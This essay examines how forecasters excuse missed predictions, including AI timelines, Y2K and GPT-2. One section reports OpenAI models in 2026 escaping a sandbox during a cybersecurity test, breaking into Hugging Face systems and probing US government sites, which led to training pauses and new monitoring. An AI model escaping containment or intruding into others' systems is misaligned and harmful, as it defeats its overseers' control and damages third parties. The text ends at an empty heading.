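Suppose a forecaster predicted human-level AI by 2025 and now says that it nearly arrived. Critics might measure how close AI came by the share of office tasks it can complete, its exam scores, or the number of jobs companies have handed over to it entirely. These measures can produce very different results for the same system, and after the deadline the forecaster can choose whichever best supports the claim.

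Agreeing beforehand on one measure of progress would help only if equal steps on it took roughly equal effort. An AI that can do 95% of the tasks in a job may take over the rest within a year, or it may stay at 95% for a decade if the remaining tasks need judgment or physical work. With the Olympiad, people knew which two problems were left, but there is no agreed list of what is left before AI reaches human level.

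### Why AI forecasters seldom use this defense

There are few clear public cases of an AI forecaster saying "it almost happened" after a predicted date has passed. In one of the better ones, Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The drive did not happen, and in February 2018 he told investors that Tesla could have done it, but only by writing so much special code for one route that it would have been gaming the test.

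The public evidence for how near Tesla came is thin. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads have to report how often the driver takes over or the system disengages. Tesla reported 182 such events in 550 miles for 2016, and no self-driving test miles there for 2017. It may have made good progress elsewhere. But even if Musk was right that Tesla could have completed the drive, success on one rehearsed route would be little evidence that the car could drive itself in general. On the same call he also used the timing defense, saying that the drive could happen within three to six months.

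Switching to the timing defense is natural in technology, where developers whose system falls just short this year can try again next year. That defense also suits a company better, since investors and customers care more about a product on its way than one that nearly existed.

The close-call defense also fits badly with the view, held by many AI forecasters, that steady growth in computing power and data drives progress. If that view is right, small accidents should make little difference to when a milestone arrives. A forecaster who blames a narrow miss on one bad decision is admitting that such decisions matter, and should have allowed for them when setting the original date.

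When AI forecasters have measured how far results fell short of a prediction, they can express the shortfall as a delay. The AI Futures Project did this when it used the gaps between its scenario and the actual results to calculate new dates. For a trend that is still rising, this is more useful than arguing about how close the prediction came.

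## The claim that an outside shock intervened

If a predicted event is not still on its way and did not nearly happen, the forecaster can still blame something the theory was never meant to cover. The forecaster may say that a shock, such as a war or a pandemic, blocked the event, or that a condition the forecast depended on was never met. For example, an economist in Tetlock's 1999 paper says that the government never tried real shock therapy.

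Forecasters can't excuse a miss by blaming something that was already present when they made the prediction. A Sovietologist who predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would tighten its control could hardly blame Gorbachev's rise to power, because Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985.

### How an unstated condition can excuse anything

Suppose the driverless taxis that the Oslo analyst predicted don't arrive by the end of 2027. Since she made the forecast, the krone has fallen, a new city council has taken office and insurers have raised their prices. She says her forecast assumed that other things would stay equal, and they didn't. She is right, but other things would have changed over any two years in Oslo.

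If she can count any change as breaking the condition, she forecast only that the taxis would arrive unless something stopped them, and no outcome could contradict that. She also gets no credit if the taxis do arrive, because a correct forecast supports her theory only if a wrong one would have counted against it.

A ceteris paribus clause is useful when the forecaster limits it in advance. The analyst could write that her forecast is void if parliament bans driverless vehicles or the road authority stops taking applications for more than three months, and that she accepts the risk of everything else. She may leave out something enormous, like a war, and it would be petty to hold her to the list in that case, but she shouldn't need such exceptions often.

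### When a shock excuses a miss

To see how much a shock excuses, one can split the likelihood ratio into two parts:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the shock if the theory is right / chance of the shock if the rival is right) × (chance of a miss, given the shock, if the theory is right / the same chance if the rival is right)

Suppose that in 2019 one analyst expected air travel to grow by 5% the next year and another expected 1%. In 2020 passenger numbers fell by about 60% because of Covid-19. The pandemic was equally likely whichever analyst was right about the airline business, and once it happened, so was a fall of that size. Both parts of the ratio are therefore 1, so the miss isn't evidence for either view, and the second analyst deserves no credit for coming closer.

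The table applies the same calculation to a fast and a slow theory about an AI milestone. Each starts at 0.50, and all the numbers are invented.

| Shock | Chance of the shock: fast, slow | Chance of a miss given the shock: fast, slow | Confidence in the fast theory afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake closes the main chip factories | 2%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 0.50 |
| Governments halt AI development | 5%, 25% | 100%, 100% | 0.17 |
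| Chip shortage | 20%, 20% | 30%, 80% | 0.27 |

The earthquake fully excuses the missed forecast. The government halt also makes the milestone impossible, but supporters of the fast theory had said that governments wouldn't stop anyone because they were too eager to win a race, so the halt counts against them. Blaming the chip shortage contradicts their theory, because they had argued that clever methods matter more than chips and that progress would continue through a shortage.

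An outside shock can show that a forecast was overconfident even if it doesn't count against the forecaster's theory. Suppose ten unrelated kinds of disruption could each block an event, and each has a 4% chance of occurring before the deadline. The chance of at least one is about 34%. A forecaster who thinks the event is 90% likely without any disruption should therefore forecast about 60%. A forecaster who blames a different freak event for every miss has been leaving this combined risk out of the forecasts, even though nobody could have predicted which disruption would occur.

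### Minsky and the wrong problems

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a textbook on computation that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

Minsky gave more than one explanation for the delay. In 1982 he told the journal *Science* that the AI problem was among the hardest science had ever taken on. This was partly a concession, since he had misjudged that difficulty. By 2001 he was putting more of the blame on his colleagues. In a talk about why nobody had built HAL, the thinking computer in the film *2001*, he said that researchers had neglected central problems such as commonsense reasoning and worked instead on things like neural networks and genetic algorithms. In a speech at Boston University in 2003 he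 said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He made an exception for Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project was entering everyday knowledge into a computer by hand.

This is the failed-condition defense, but Minsky had not stated the condition in 1967. The condition also seems to be part of the forecast, since he was predicting what researchers would achieve in a generation, and that depends on what they choose to work on. He had more influence over that choice than almost anyone. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks that is often said to have discouraged research on them for years.

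Unlike most excuses, Minsky's explanation implies a prediction, that hand-built common sense would succeed and neural networks would not. Lenat's team worked on Cyc for decades from 1984 without getting close to general intelligence. Large neural networks trained on text now do much of the everyday reasoning that Minsky thought the field had neglected. He seems to have been right that common sense was central and that few people were working on it directly, but he was wrong about which approach would succeed.

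Someone defending the 1967 forecast could instead blame governments for cutting AI funding in the 1970s. In Britain the cuts followed a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that the field had fallen far short of its promises. If governments cut funding because the promised results hadn't come, the failure partly caused the cuts that are supposed to excuse it.

### Goertzel's ten years

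Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", attached a condition to his forecast when he made it. In a 2006 talk in Helsinki, he argued that a "positive singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for people, could be ten years away "if we really, really try". An effort on that scale mostly takes money, and Goertzel was then running a small AI company with little funding.

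The ten years ended in 2016 without a singularity. A defender can say that nobody really tried, which is believable for most of the decade. But Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for several hundred million dollars, and in December 2015 a group of backers pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI. Goertzel's wording leaves open whether this counts as trying, so someone can still argue that it came too late or went to the wrong methods.

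He could have tied his forecast to a specific sum, for example a 50% chance by 2016 if one project received $50 million a year from 2007. Without that funding, the forecast would not count for or against him. A researcher who needs funding has an obvious interest in saying that funding is all that's missing. The claim may still be true, but a potential funder should ask what would have to happen in the first two years for the money to look well spent.

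### As fast as is technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly made its dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Brendan Halstead, who forecasts alongside Kokotajlo and Lifland, put his median for an Automated Coder at January 2029, with an 80% range from January 2027 to January 2050.

The group thought such conditional dates were more informative than a guess at how much governments or companies would slow things down. That seems reasonable, because someone can understand AI research well and have no idea what a legislature will do. Stating the condition in advance is also more honest than leaving it out, because the group can't invent it later to explain a miss.

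But the dates are now harder to test. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without restraint, and some restraint will always exist, if only because companies spend time on safety checks. If every small slowdown voids the forecast, the group again has a clause that can excuse any missed prediction.

The word "technically" is also ambiguous. Halstead thought it plausible that alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) would become the bottleneck for automated coding. Suppose a company stops training because it can't control its models. Someone could call this a voluntary slowdown, which violates the forecast's condition, or a technical obstacle, which the forecast should have allowed for. It would help if the group chose one reading now.

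Readers who want to know when something will happen also need the chance of a slowdown. If someone accepts Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date, their overall probability of an Automated Coder by then should be about 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The group could publish both numbers, which would keep its technical forecast separate and still give outsiders something to score.

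### How much delay the 2026 pauses can excuse

A shock can excuse only about as much delay as it caused. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a good case for applying this limit because their lengths are known.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models the company planned to release. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that this pause began in late July. On September 20, another model got onto the internet. The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1,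 according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The forecaster can fairly blame them if a milestone due by the end of 2026 arrives in late January 2027, but they would account for about 7% of a year-long delay.

The setback was probably larger. In August, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. If the October restart included that run, it had been waiting for about ten weeks. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would start a new run instead of resuming the one involved in the September escape, so some work may have been lost.

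The new monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). If this overhead applied to all the company's computing and slowed research in proportion, which greatly overstates its effect, a year's progress would take 1.2 years, a delay of about two and a half months. Adding the ten weeks brings the total to just under five months, not counting any work that the abandoned run had to repeat, so a forecaster can't use these pauses to explain a two-year delay.

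All of this concerns only OpenAI, but a forecast about the first AI to reach some level depends on whichever company gets there first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as slower releases, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Even so, if Anthropic was in the lead, a forecaster can't blame a missed prediction on the full length of OpenAI's delay.

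Whether a delay excuses a missed forecast also depends on the resolution criterion. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is a real delay for a forecast about what the public can use, but it doesn't excuse a forecast about what exists inside a company, because the model already existed.

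Forecasters can also no longer call such pauses a surprise. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it expected to "hit pause" again. Anyone who has predicted a date since then should have allowed for more pauses.

The pauses may even support some of the theories whose dates they delay. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems become both very capable and hard to control, and in one of its endings the leading company deliberately slows down. If an escape serious enough to stop training had a 30% chance under the fast theory and a 10% chance under the slow one, the escape should raise confidence in the fast theory from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the pause slightly delays its dates. A skeptic can answer that the September model only exploited what Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security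 overhaul* (2026) calls a configuration error, which suggests careless security as much as a powerful AI. That is a fair reason to use a ratio smaller than 3 between the two probabilities, though the July break-in is harder to explain this way.

### Chip shortages and power limits

A shortage of chips rarely has a start and end date like a pause, but its size can be converted into a delay. If the computing power a company can use normally grows by a factor g each year, and a shortage leaves it with a fraction f of what it expected, then:

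delay in years = log(1/f) / log(g)

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a company that gets 80% of the computing it expected falls about two months behind. A company that gets half falls six months behind, and one that gets a quarter falls a full year behind. These figures assume that progress depends only on computing. If better methods also contribute, the same shortage causes a shorter delay.

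A shortage of about this size occurred in 2023. That September Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said the company could meet only about 80% of customers' needs for a packaging step used in AI chips, and the shortage should ease in about a year and a half. By the formula, that might excuse a prediction for being a couple of months late. A forecaster who set a date after Liu's remarks can't use even that excuse, because the shortage was already public knowledge.

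Forecasters have had plenty of warning that electricity could limit AI, too. In a June 2024 essay on AI, Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. Two months later, Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and delays inside the hardware as possible limits, and concluded that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. An unexpected refusal to connect one large data center to the grid could still be a shock, but the company can often build or rent elsewhere, which limits the delay.

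The excuse is especially awkward for anyone who holds that computing power drives AI progress, because the supply of chips and electricity is then the main thing they have to forecast. Some shortages also result from AI's success. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much computing, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A forecaster who expected AI to become very useful should have expected heavy demand for it. Since OpenAI dealt with the shortage by turning away new customers, it isn't clear that the shortage slowed its research.

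## The claim that the prediction prevented itself

A forecaster who claims that a prediction was self-negating says that the forecast itself stopped the event, whereas one who blames an outside shock says that something unrelated to the forecast did. For the self-negating defense to hold, people must have heard the warning, believed it and acted on it, and their action must have prevented something that would otherwise have happened. The defense fails if everybody heard the warning but nobody acted on it, or if people prepared for a disaster that was never coming.

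None of the four statements Tetlock put to his experts in 1998 claimed that a prediction had prevented itself, so his study didn't measure how readily people agree with that claim. He raised the problem later, when writing about intelligence agencies. If an agency had foreseen and stopped the attacks of September 11, 2001, its accurate warning might have looked like a false alarm.

### Prophecies that fulfill or defeat themselves

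The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of forecasts that change their own outcomes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because too many depositors withdraw their money after hearing a rumor that it is insolvent. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Such a prophecy fails because people who hear it change their behavior.

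Merton added that whoever spread the rumor will cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right all along. Similarly, someone whose warning doesn't come true can cite the lack of a disaster as proof that the warning worked.

Econlib's example of Merton's idea is that twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation helped spur research into better crops. Some of the warnings may well have had that effect, but the biologist Paul Ehrlich can't use this defense for his. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that it was too late to prevent hundreds of millions of people from starving in the 1970s, whatever emergency programs anyone started. His book also didn't cause the crop research. When it was published, high-yield wheat from research that Norman Borlaug had joined in Mexico in the 1940s was already reaching fields in India and Pakistan.

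### When a published forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any influential forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how the economists Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954. Simon made the chess prediction three years later. Grunberg and Modigliani, working together, distinguished private forecasts from public ones, because only public ones can change the outcome.

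In an invented example, an engineer privately thinks that a dam has a 60% chance of failing this year. The more alarming her published forecast, the more the owner will spend on repairs. If she publishes a probability p, the dam's chance of failing becomes:

true chance = 0.6 − 0.5p

If she publishes 0.6, the true chance drops to 0.3, and if she publishes 0.2, it drops to 0.5. Her public forecast p is accurate only if p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. So an accurate public forecast exists, but it differs from the 0.6 that would be accurate if she kept it private.

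Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that there is always at least one forecast that will come true even after people react to it, if their response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

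Real decisions often do change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the dam has a 70% chance of failing, or 20% if the owner drains the reservoir, and the owner will drain it only if the published forecast is 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be right.

The forecaster also needs to know how people will respond to the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed forecasters know how far the public will believe them. Without that knowledge, forecasters may be unable to find an accurate forecast even if one exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that in some well-behaved model economies, an accurate forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

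### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction, which covers any prediction that influences its own outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route, which then fills with traffic because so many drivers take it.

When data changes, developers usually retrain the model on whatever happened after the last version. The engineer could do the same over a series of similar dams, each time publishing the true chance that followed her previous forecast. Starting from 60%, she would publish 30%, 45% and 37.5%, getting steadily closer to 40%. But this works only if the owners react mildly. If the true chance were 0.9 − 1.25p, 40% would still be the right forecast, but her forecasts would go from 60% to 15%, 71% and then 1%. Perdomo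 and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the predictions.

Scoring can also reward a slightly wrong forecast. With the original formula, the engineer's average Brier penalty is lowest if she publishes 42.5%, even though the true chance of failure is then 38.75%. The extra alarm makes failure less likely and the outcome easier to predict. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes this trade-off between being accurate and making the world more predictable.

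In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can get around sudden jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. If the owner drains the reservoir whenever the forecast reaches 50%, the engineer could publish 49.9% three times in five and 50% otherwise. The true chance would average 50%, about what she forecast. That would be little help to people living below the dam. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

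### What the forecaster left out

Suppose the engineer publishes 60%, the owner makes repairs and the dam holds. She can truthfully say that her warning helped. But if she meant 60% as the chance that the dam would fail, she was still wrong, because the chance after publication was 30%. She had assessed the dam correctly but misjudged how the owner would respond to her forecast.

This defense often replaces one error with another, because forecasters who expect people to listen should include the likely response in their estimate. Those who didn't expect anyone to listen have a better excuse, but they have to explain why so many people listened.

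She avoids this error if she says "60% if the owner does nothing". *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests interpreting the output of some hospital software this way. A program that warns of danger to an intensive-care patient is meant to make its own prediction fail, so its output is best understood as the risk if the program weren't in use. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such cases, because a correct prediction may mean the treatment didn't work.

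Once someone has acted, though, a conditional forecast is hard to check. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some danger is real. If it is, the chance of disaster is 80% when nobody acts and 10% when people do. If it isn't, the chance is 2% either way. The table shows how confident the reader should be, after no disaster happens, that the danger was real.

| | Chance of no disaster if the danger is real | Chance of no disaster if it isn't | Confidence afterward |
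|---|---|---|---|
| People acted | 90% | 98% | 0.48 |
| Nobody acted | 20% | 98% | 0.17 |

The defense is hard to refute because, once people have acted, the absence of a disaster is almost as likely if the danger was real as if it wasn't. But that absence doesn't vindicate the forecaster, since it slightly lowers the reader's confidence in the forecast. To learn more, the reader needs a place where people took little action.

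### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager warned of the problem in a *Computerworld* article called "Doomsday 2000" and urged companies to start repairs. In 1998 President Bill Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort. The US Commerce Department estimated the country's total cost at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong in January 2000.

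The first steps in the causal chain are well documented in this case. De Jager had said that repairs could avert the trouble, and governments and companies paid for repairs because of warnings like his. Engineers had also seen programs fail in tests when they set the clocks forward.

But Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare for Y2K, and they had few serious failures either. The US State Department had been worried enough about power and heating to let nonessential embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. The economist John Quiggin later used such comparisons to argue that waiting and fixing whatever broke would often have been cheaper.

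The comparison isn't entirely fair. Some of these countries depended less on computers, and those that started late could copy repairs others had tested or install corrected versions from the same software companies. Comparisons within the United States avoid some of these problems. By September 1999 only about 28% of American schools had finished work on their critical systems, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Neither group had widespread trouble, though some of these schools and businesses would also have received corrected software.

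At least one unfixed Y2K bug harmed people. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down syndrome. Repairs elsewhere very probably prevented similar mistakes, but the evidence that they prevented a collapse of power grids or the economy is much weaker.

The strength of this defense depends on when someone made the forecast. In 1998 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession caused by the Y2K bug at 70%. Large repair programs were already under way, so repairs could excuse his miss only if they went beyond what he should have expected.

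### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company released a small version and held back the full one because of concerns that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of these harms, so its warning was too vague to count as a missed forecast. People still cite it as a false alarm. Someone defending the warning could say the delay gave everyone time to prepare.

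If OpenAI's delay alone had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared once anyone could download the full model. In August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

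Preparation during the nine months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model might still have made the release safer. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but didn't think it was accurate enough to use alone. A simpler explanation for why the predicted harm didn't occur is that GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and propagandists could already hire people who wrote better.

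The worry about misuse was more reasonable for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its models, though none of the operations had reached much of an audience. This gives some support to the defense that the 2019 warning was right but early, but not to the claim that holding back GPT-2 prevented a disaster. The delay could still have been prudent even if it prevented nothing.

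### AI and the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI made fakes easy to produce. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

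Companies and governments responded to the danger. In February the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without consent, and 20 technology companies signed an agreement to fight deceptive election content. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the November election.

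The flood of convincing fakes didn't arrive. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined, and no evidence that they changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. These counts miss fakes that nobody detected, and it is hard to measure how any message affects a vote.

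Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They also believed that making more misinformation had little effect because there was already plenty for anyone who wanted to believe it.

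If that is right, the safeguards don't explain why the flood of fakes never came. ChatGPT's filter did block 250,000 requests, but nobody knows how many of them were jokes. People who wanted fakes could also use less restricted tools. In August 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok began making images of the candidates with few limits. Most of the political images that spread widely were obvious jokes or propaganda that fooled few people.

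In 2023, before most of these measures existed, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected viral WhatsApp messages in India and found AI-made content in only about 1% of them. The tools improved over the following year, so this doesn't show what 2024 would have looked like without safeguards. But it fits better with low demand for AI fakes than with companies narrowly preventing their mass spread. The measures may have stopped some individual cases, especially robocalls, but there is little sign that they averted the predicted crisis.

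### Why the defense suits harm better than capability

People who hear a credible warning of harm usually try to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, for example, that doctors predict a disease partly so that they can stop it. But people who hear that AI will soon do valuable work tend to invest in it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors joining a bank run. Investors in AI have mostly behaved like trackers, so a forecaster whose optimistic prediction attracted money but still failed has less of an excuse than one whose prediction nobody heard.

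Hinton's forecast about radiologists might have affected their jobs by putting students off. In a British survey published in 2020, about half of the medical students said that AI made them less likely to choose radiology. A shortage of new radiologists could have kept demand for existing ones high. But American hospitals went on training radiologists, and offered a record number of places in 2025. Even if every student had stayed away, software could still have got better at reading scans.

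*AI 2027* forecasts both capability and harm, so its authors could use this defense if governments slowed development because of it. US Vice President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, but there is no good evidence that this led the government to slow AI down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed escapes by its own models, so they aren't good evidence that the scenario worked as a warning either. The scenario may even have sped up the race by convincing some readers that their country or company had to win it.

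### Evidence that a warning worked

The claim is well supported in the case of Cyclone Phailin, which hit the Indian state of Odisha in 2013. Officials evacuated around a million people because of the forecasts, and fewer than 50 died. A cyclone in 1999 had killed about 10,000 people there. Phailin was somewhat weaker, and the state had built more shelters by 2013, but the evacuation still mattered. The storm's arrival also confirmed that the danger was real.

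A forecaster who claims to have prevented an event should be able to point to a statement made beforehand that action could avert it, as de Jager could and Ehrlich couldn't. Decision-makers should have cited the warning when they acted, ideally in records from the time, because forecasters and decision-makers may both like to say afterward that they averted a disaster. Places that ignored the warning should also have fared worse than those that acted on it, after allowing for other differences. This last comparison is the most informative, and it counts against the broad claims about the year 2000 bug and the 2024 elections.

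With AI, there may be no group that ignored the warning and can serve as a comparison. Every leading company might adopt a safeguard at the same time, or one company's model might be able to harm everyone. Developers can instead test the same model in a sealed environment with the safeguard on and off. If the model causes serious damage only when the safeguard is off, that is good evidence that the danger was real, though it may not show how often such damage would have occurred outside the test.

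## The claim that one miss proves little

Some forecasters admit that the event they predicted did not happen and blame nobody for the miss, but still keep their theory. They may say that nobody can predict the subject, that an unlikely outcome occurred, or that their mistake was the prudent one to make. Tetlock and his co-authors anticipated something like this in *Forecasting Tournaments*, where they wrote that the losers of a contest come under pressure either to acknowledge their mistakes or to trivialize them. But a single miss is often weak evidence against a theory, so a forecaster who says so isn't necessarily trivializing the mistake.

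### Calling the subject unpredictable

In Tetlock's 1998 study, the specialists who had been wrong agreed far more than the others that politics is too unpredictable for a missed forecast to matter. Collins describes a similar change in the 2005 book, where forecasters who at first thought they were good at forecasting sounded like radical skeptics about it by the end.

Calling events unpredictable after a miss is hard to reconcile with a forecaster's earlier confidence, and it undermines their remaining forecasts. Someone who gave an AI milestone an 80% chance by 2026 and a 95% chance by 2028 can't call AI unpredictable in January 2027 and keep the 95%. Unpredictability also gives them no reason to prefer their own theory to a rival's.

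Some subjects are much more predictable than others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that physicists treat single quantum events as irreducibly random and the motion of the cosmos over billions of years as regular, with human affairs somewhere in between. If political history were a random walk, no expert should beat the others consistently. But LeCompte reports that the people who did best on Tetlock's short-term questions also did best on long-term ones and on subjects outside their specialty. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, published in Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock think that there is a point beyond which no ingenuity can improve forecasts, but that nobody knows where that point is.

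AI may help to find the limit on how accurately events can be forecast. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasting systems have come close to the accuracy of the best humans. If they level off there, people were probably near the limit already. If they keep improving, much of what forecasters called unpredictable was predictable but too hard for them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats a decade of surprises about AI as evidence that its progress is hard to forecast. But in most of the surprises it lists, experts expected too little progress, and people can correct for an error that keeps the same direction. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best system scored 50%. Steinhardt had also expected too little,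 and he responded by publishing his own forecasts for the following year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that he slightly overestimated the result on MATH and underestimated the one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but both fell well inside his predicted range. Two results aren't many, but he had learned something from the miss, which would have been impossible if AI progress were hopelessly unpredictable.

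AI forecasters who dismissed forecasting altogether after a missed date are hard to find. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is sometimes mentioned because he told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term", but he had no missed date to excuse. That January, he had told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029, and he had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in the same interview. He was also rejecting the word rather than forecasting itself, since he told CNBC that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially. Someone can consistently reject the term and still predict progress, but should then restate the forecast in terms that others can check.

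### Bad luck and calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, name weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers as two of the few well-calibrated groups. Both make many forecasts and learn the results quickly. Someone who makes three big predictions about AI in a decade has neither advantage.

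If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten unrelated predictions at 80%, there is about a 3% chance that five or more will fail. For a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only half the time, the chance is about 62%. Ten results can therefore be enough to reveal serious overconfidence, but it would take 60 or more to tell an 80% success rate from a 70% one with much assurance. After a single miss, someone who had thought a forecaster's true rate was equally likely to be 80% or 50% should give the lower rate a probability of about 71%. The miss is a reason to suspect overconfidence, but there is still about a 29% chance that the forecaster is well calibrated and was unlucky.

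Repeated misses make bad luck a less likely explanation, but how much less likely depends on whether the predictions were related. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three AI milestones a 5% chance of arriving by some date, and all three arrive. If the milestones are independent, the chance of all three arriving is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But AI milestones share causes, such as a better training method or a jump in spending. If one cause brings either all three or none, the chance is 1 in 20, the same as for one milestone.

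Something in between is more realistic. Suppose she thinks unusually fast progress has a 4% chance of happening, and that each milestone has an 80% chance if it does and just under a 2% chance if it doesn't. Each milestone still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now about 1 in 49.

Her three misses are then much less embarrassing than they would be at odds of 1 in 8,000. But if she believes the milestones share a cause, she has to revise her other forecasts after the first surprise. Once one milestone arrives, her probability of unusually fast progress should rise from 4% to 64%, and her forecast for each of the other two should rise from 5% to about 52%. If she calls the first miss bad luck and leaves the others at 5%, she is treating the milestones as unrelated, so she can't cite their shared cause when the others arrive too.

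With so few results, it also helps to check the reasons behind a forecast. Steinhardt had listed in advance what he thought would raise the MATH score, and afterward he compared the list with what happened. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. A forecaster who gets the reasons mostly right but the number wrong can more plausibly blame bad luck than one who can't explain how they got the number.

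### The 2022 tournament

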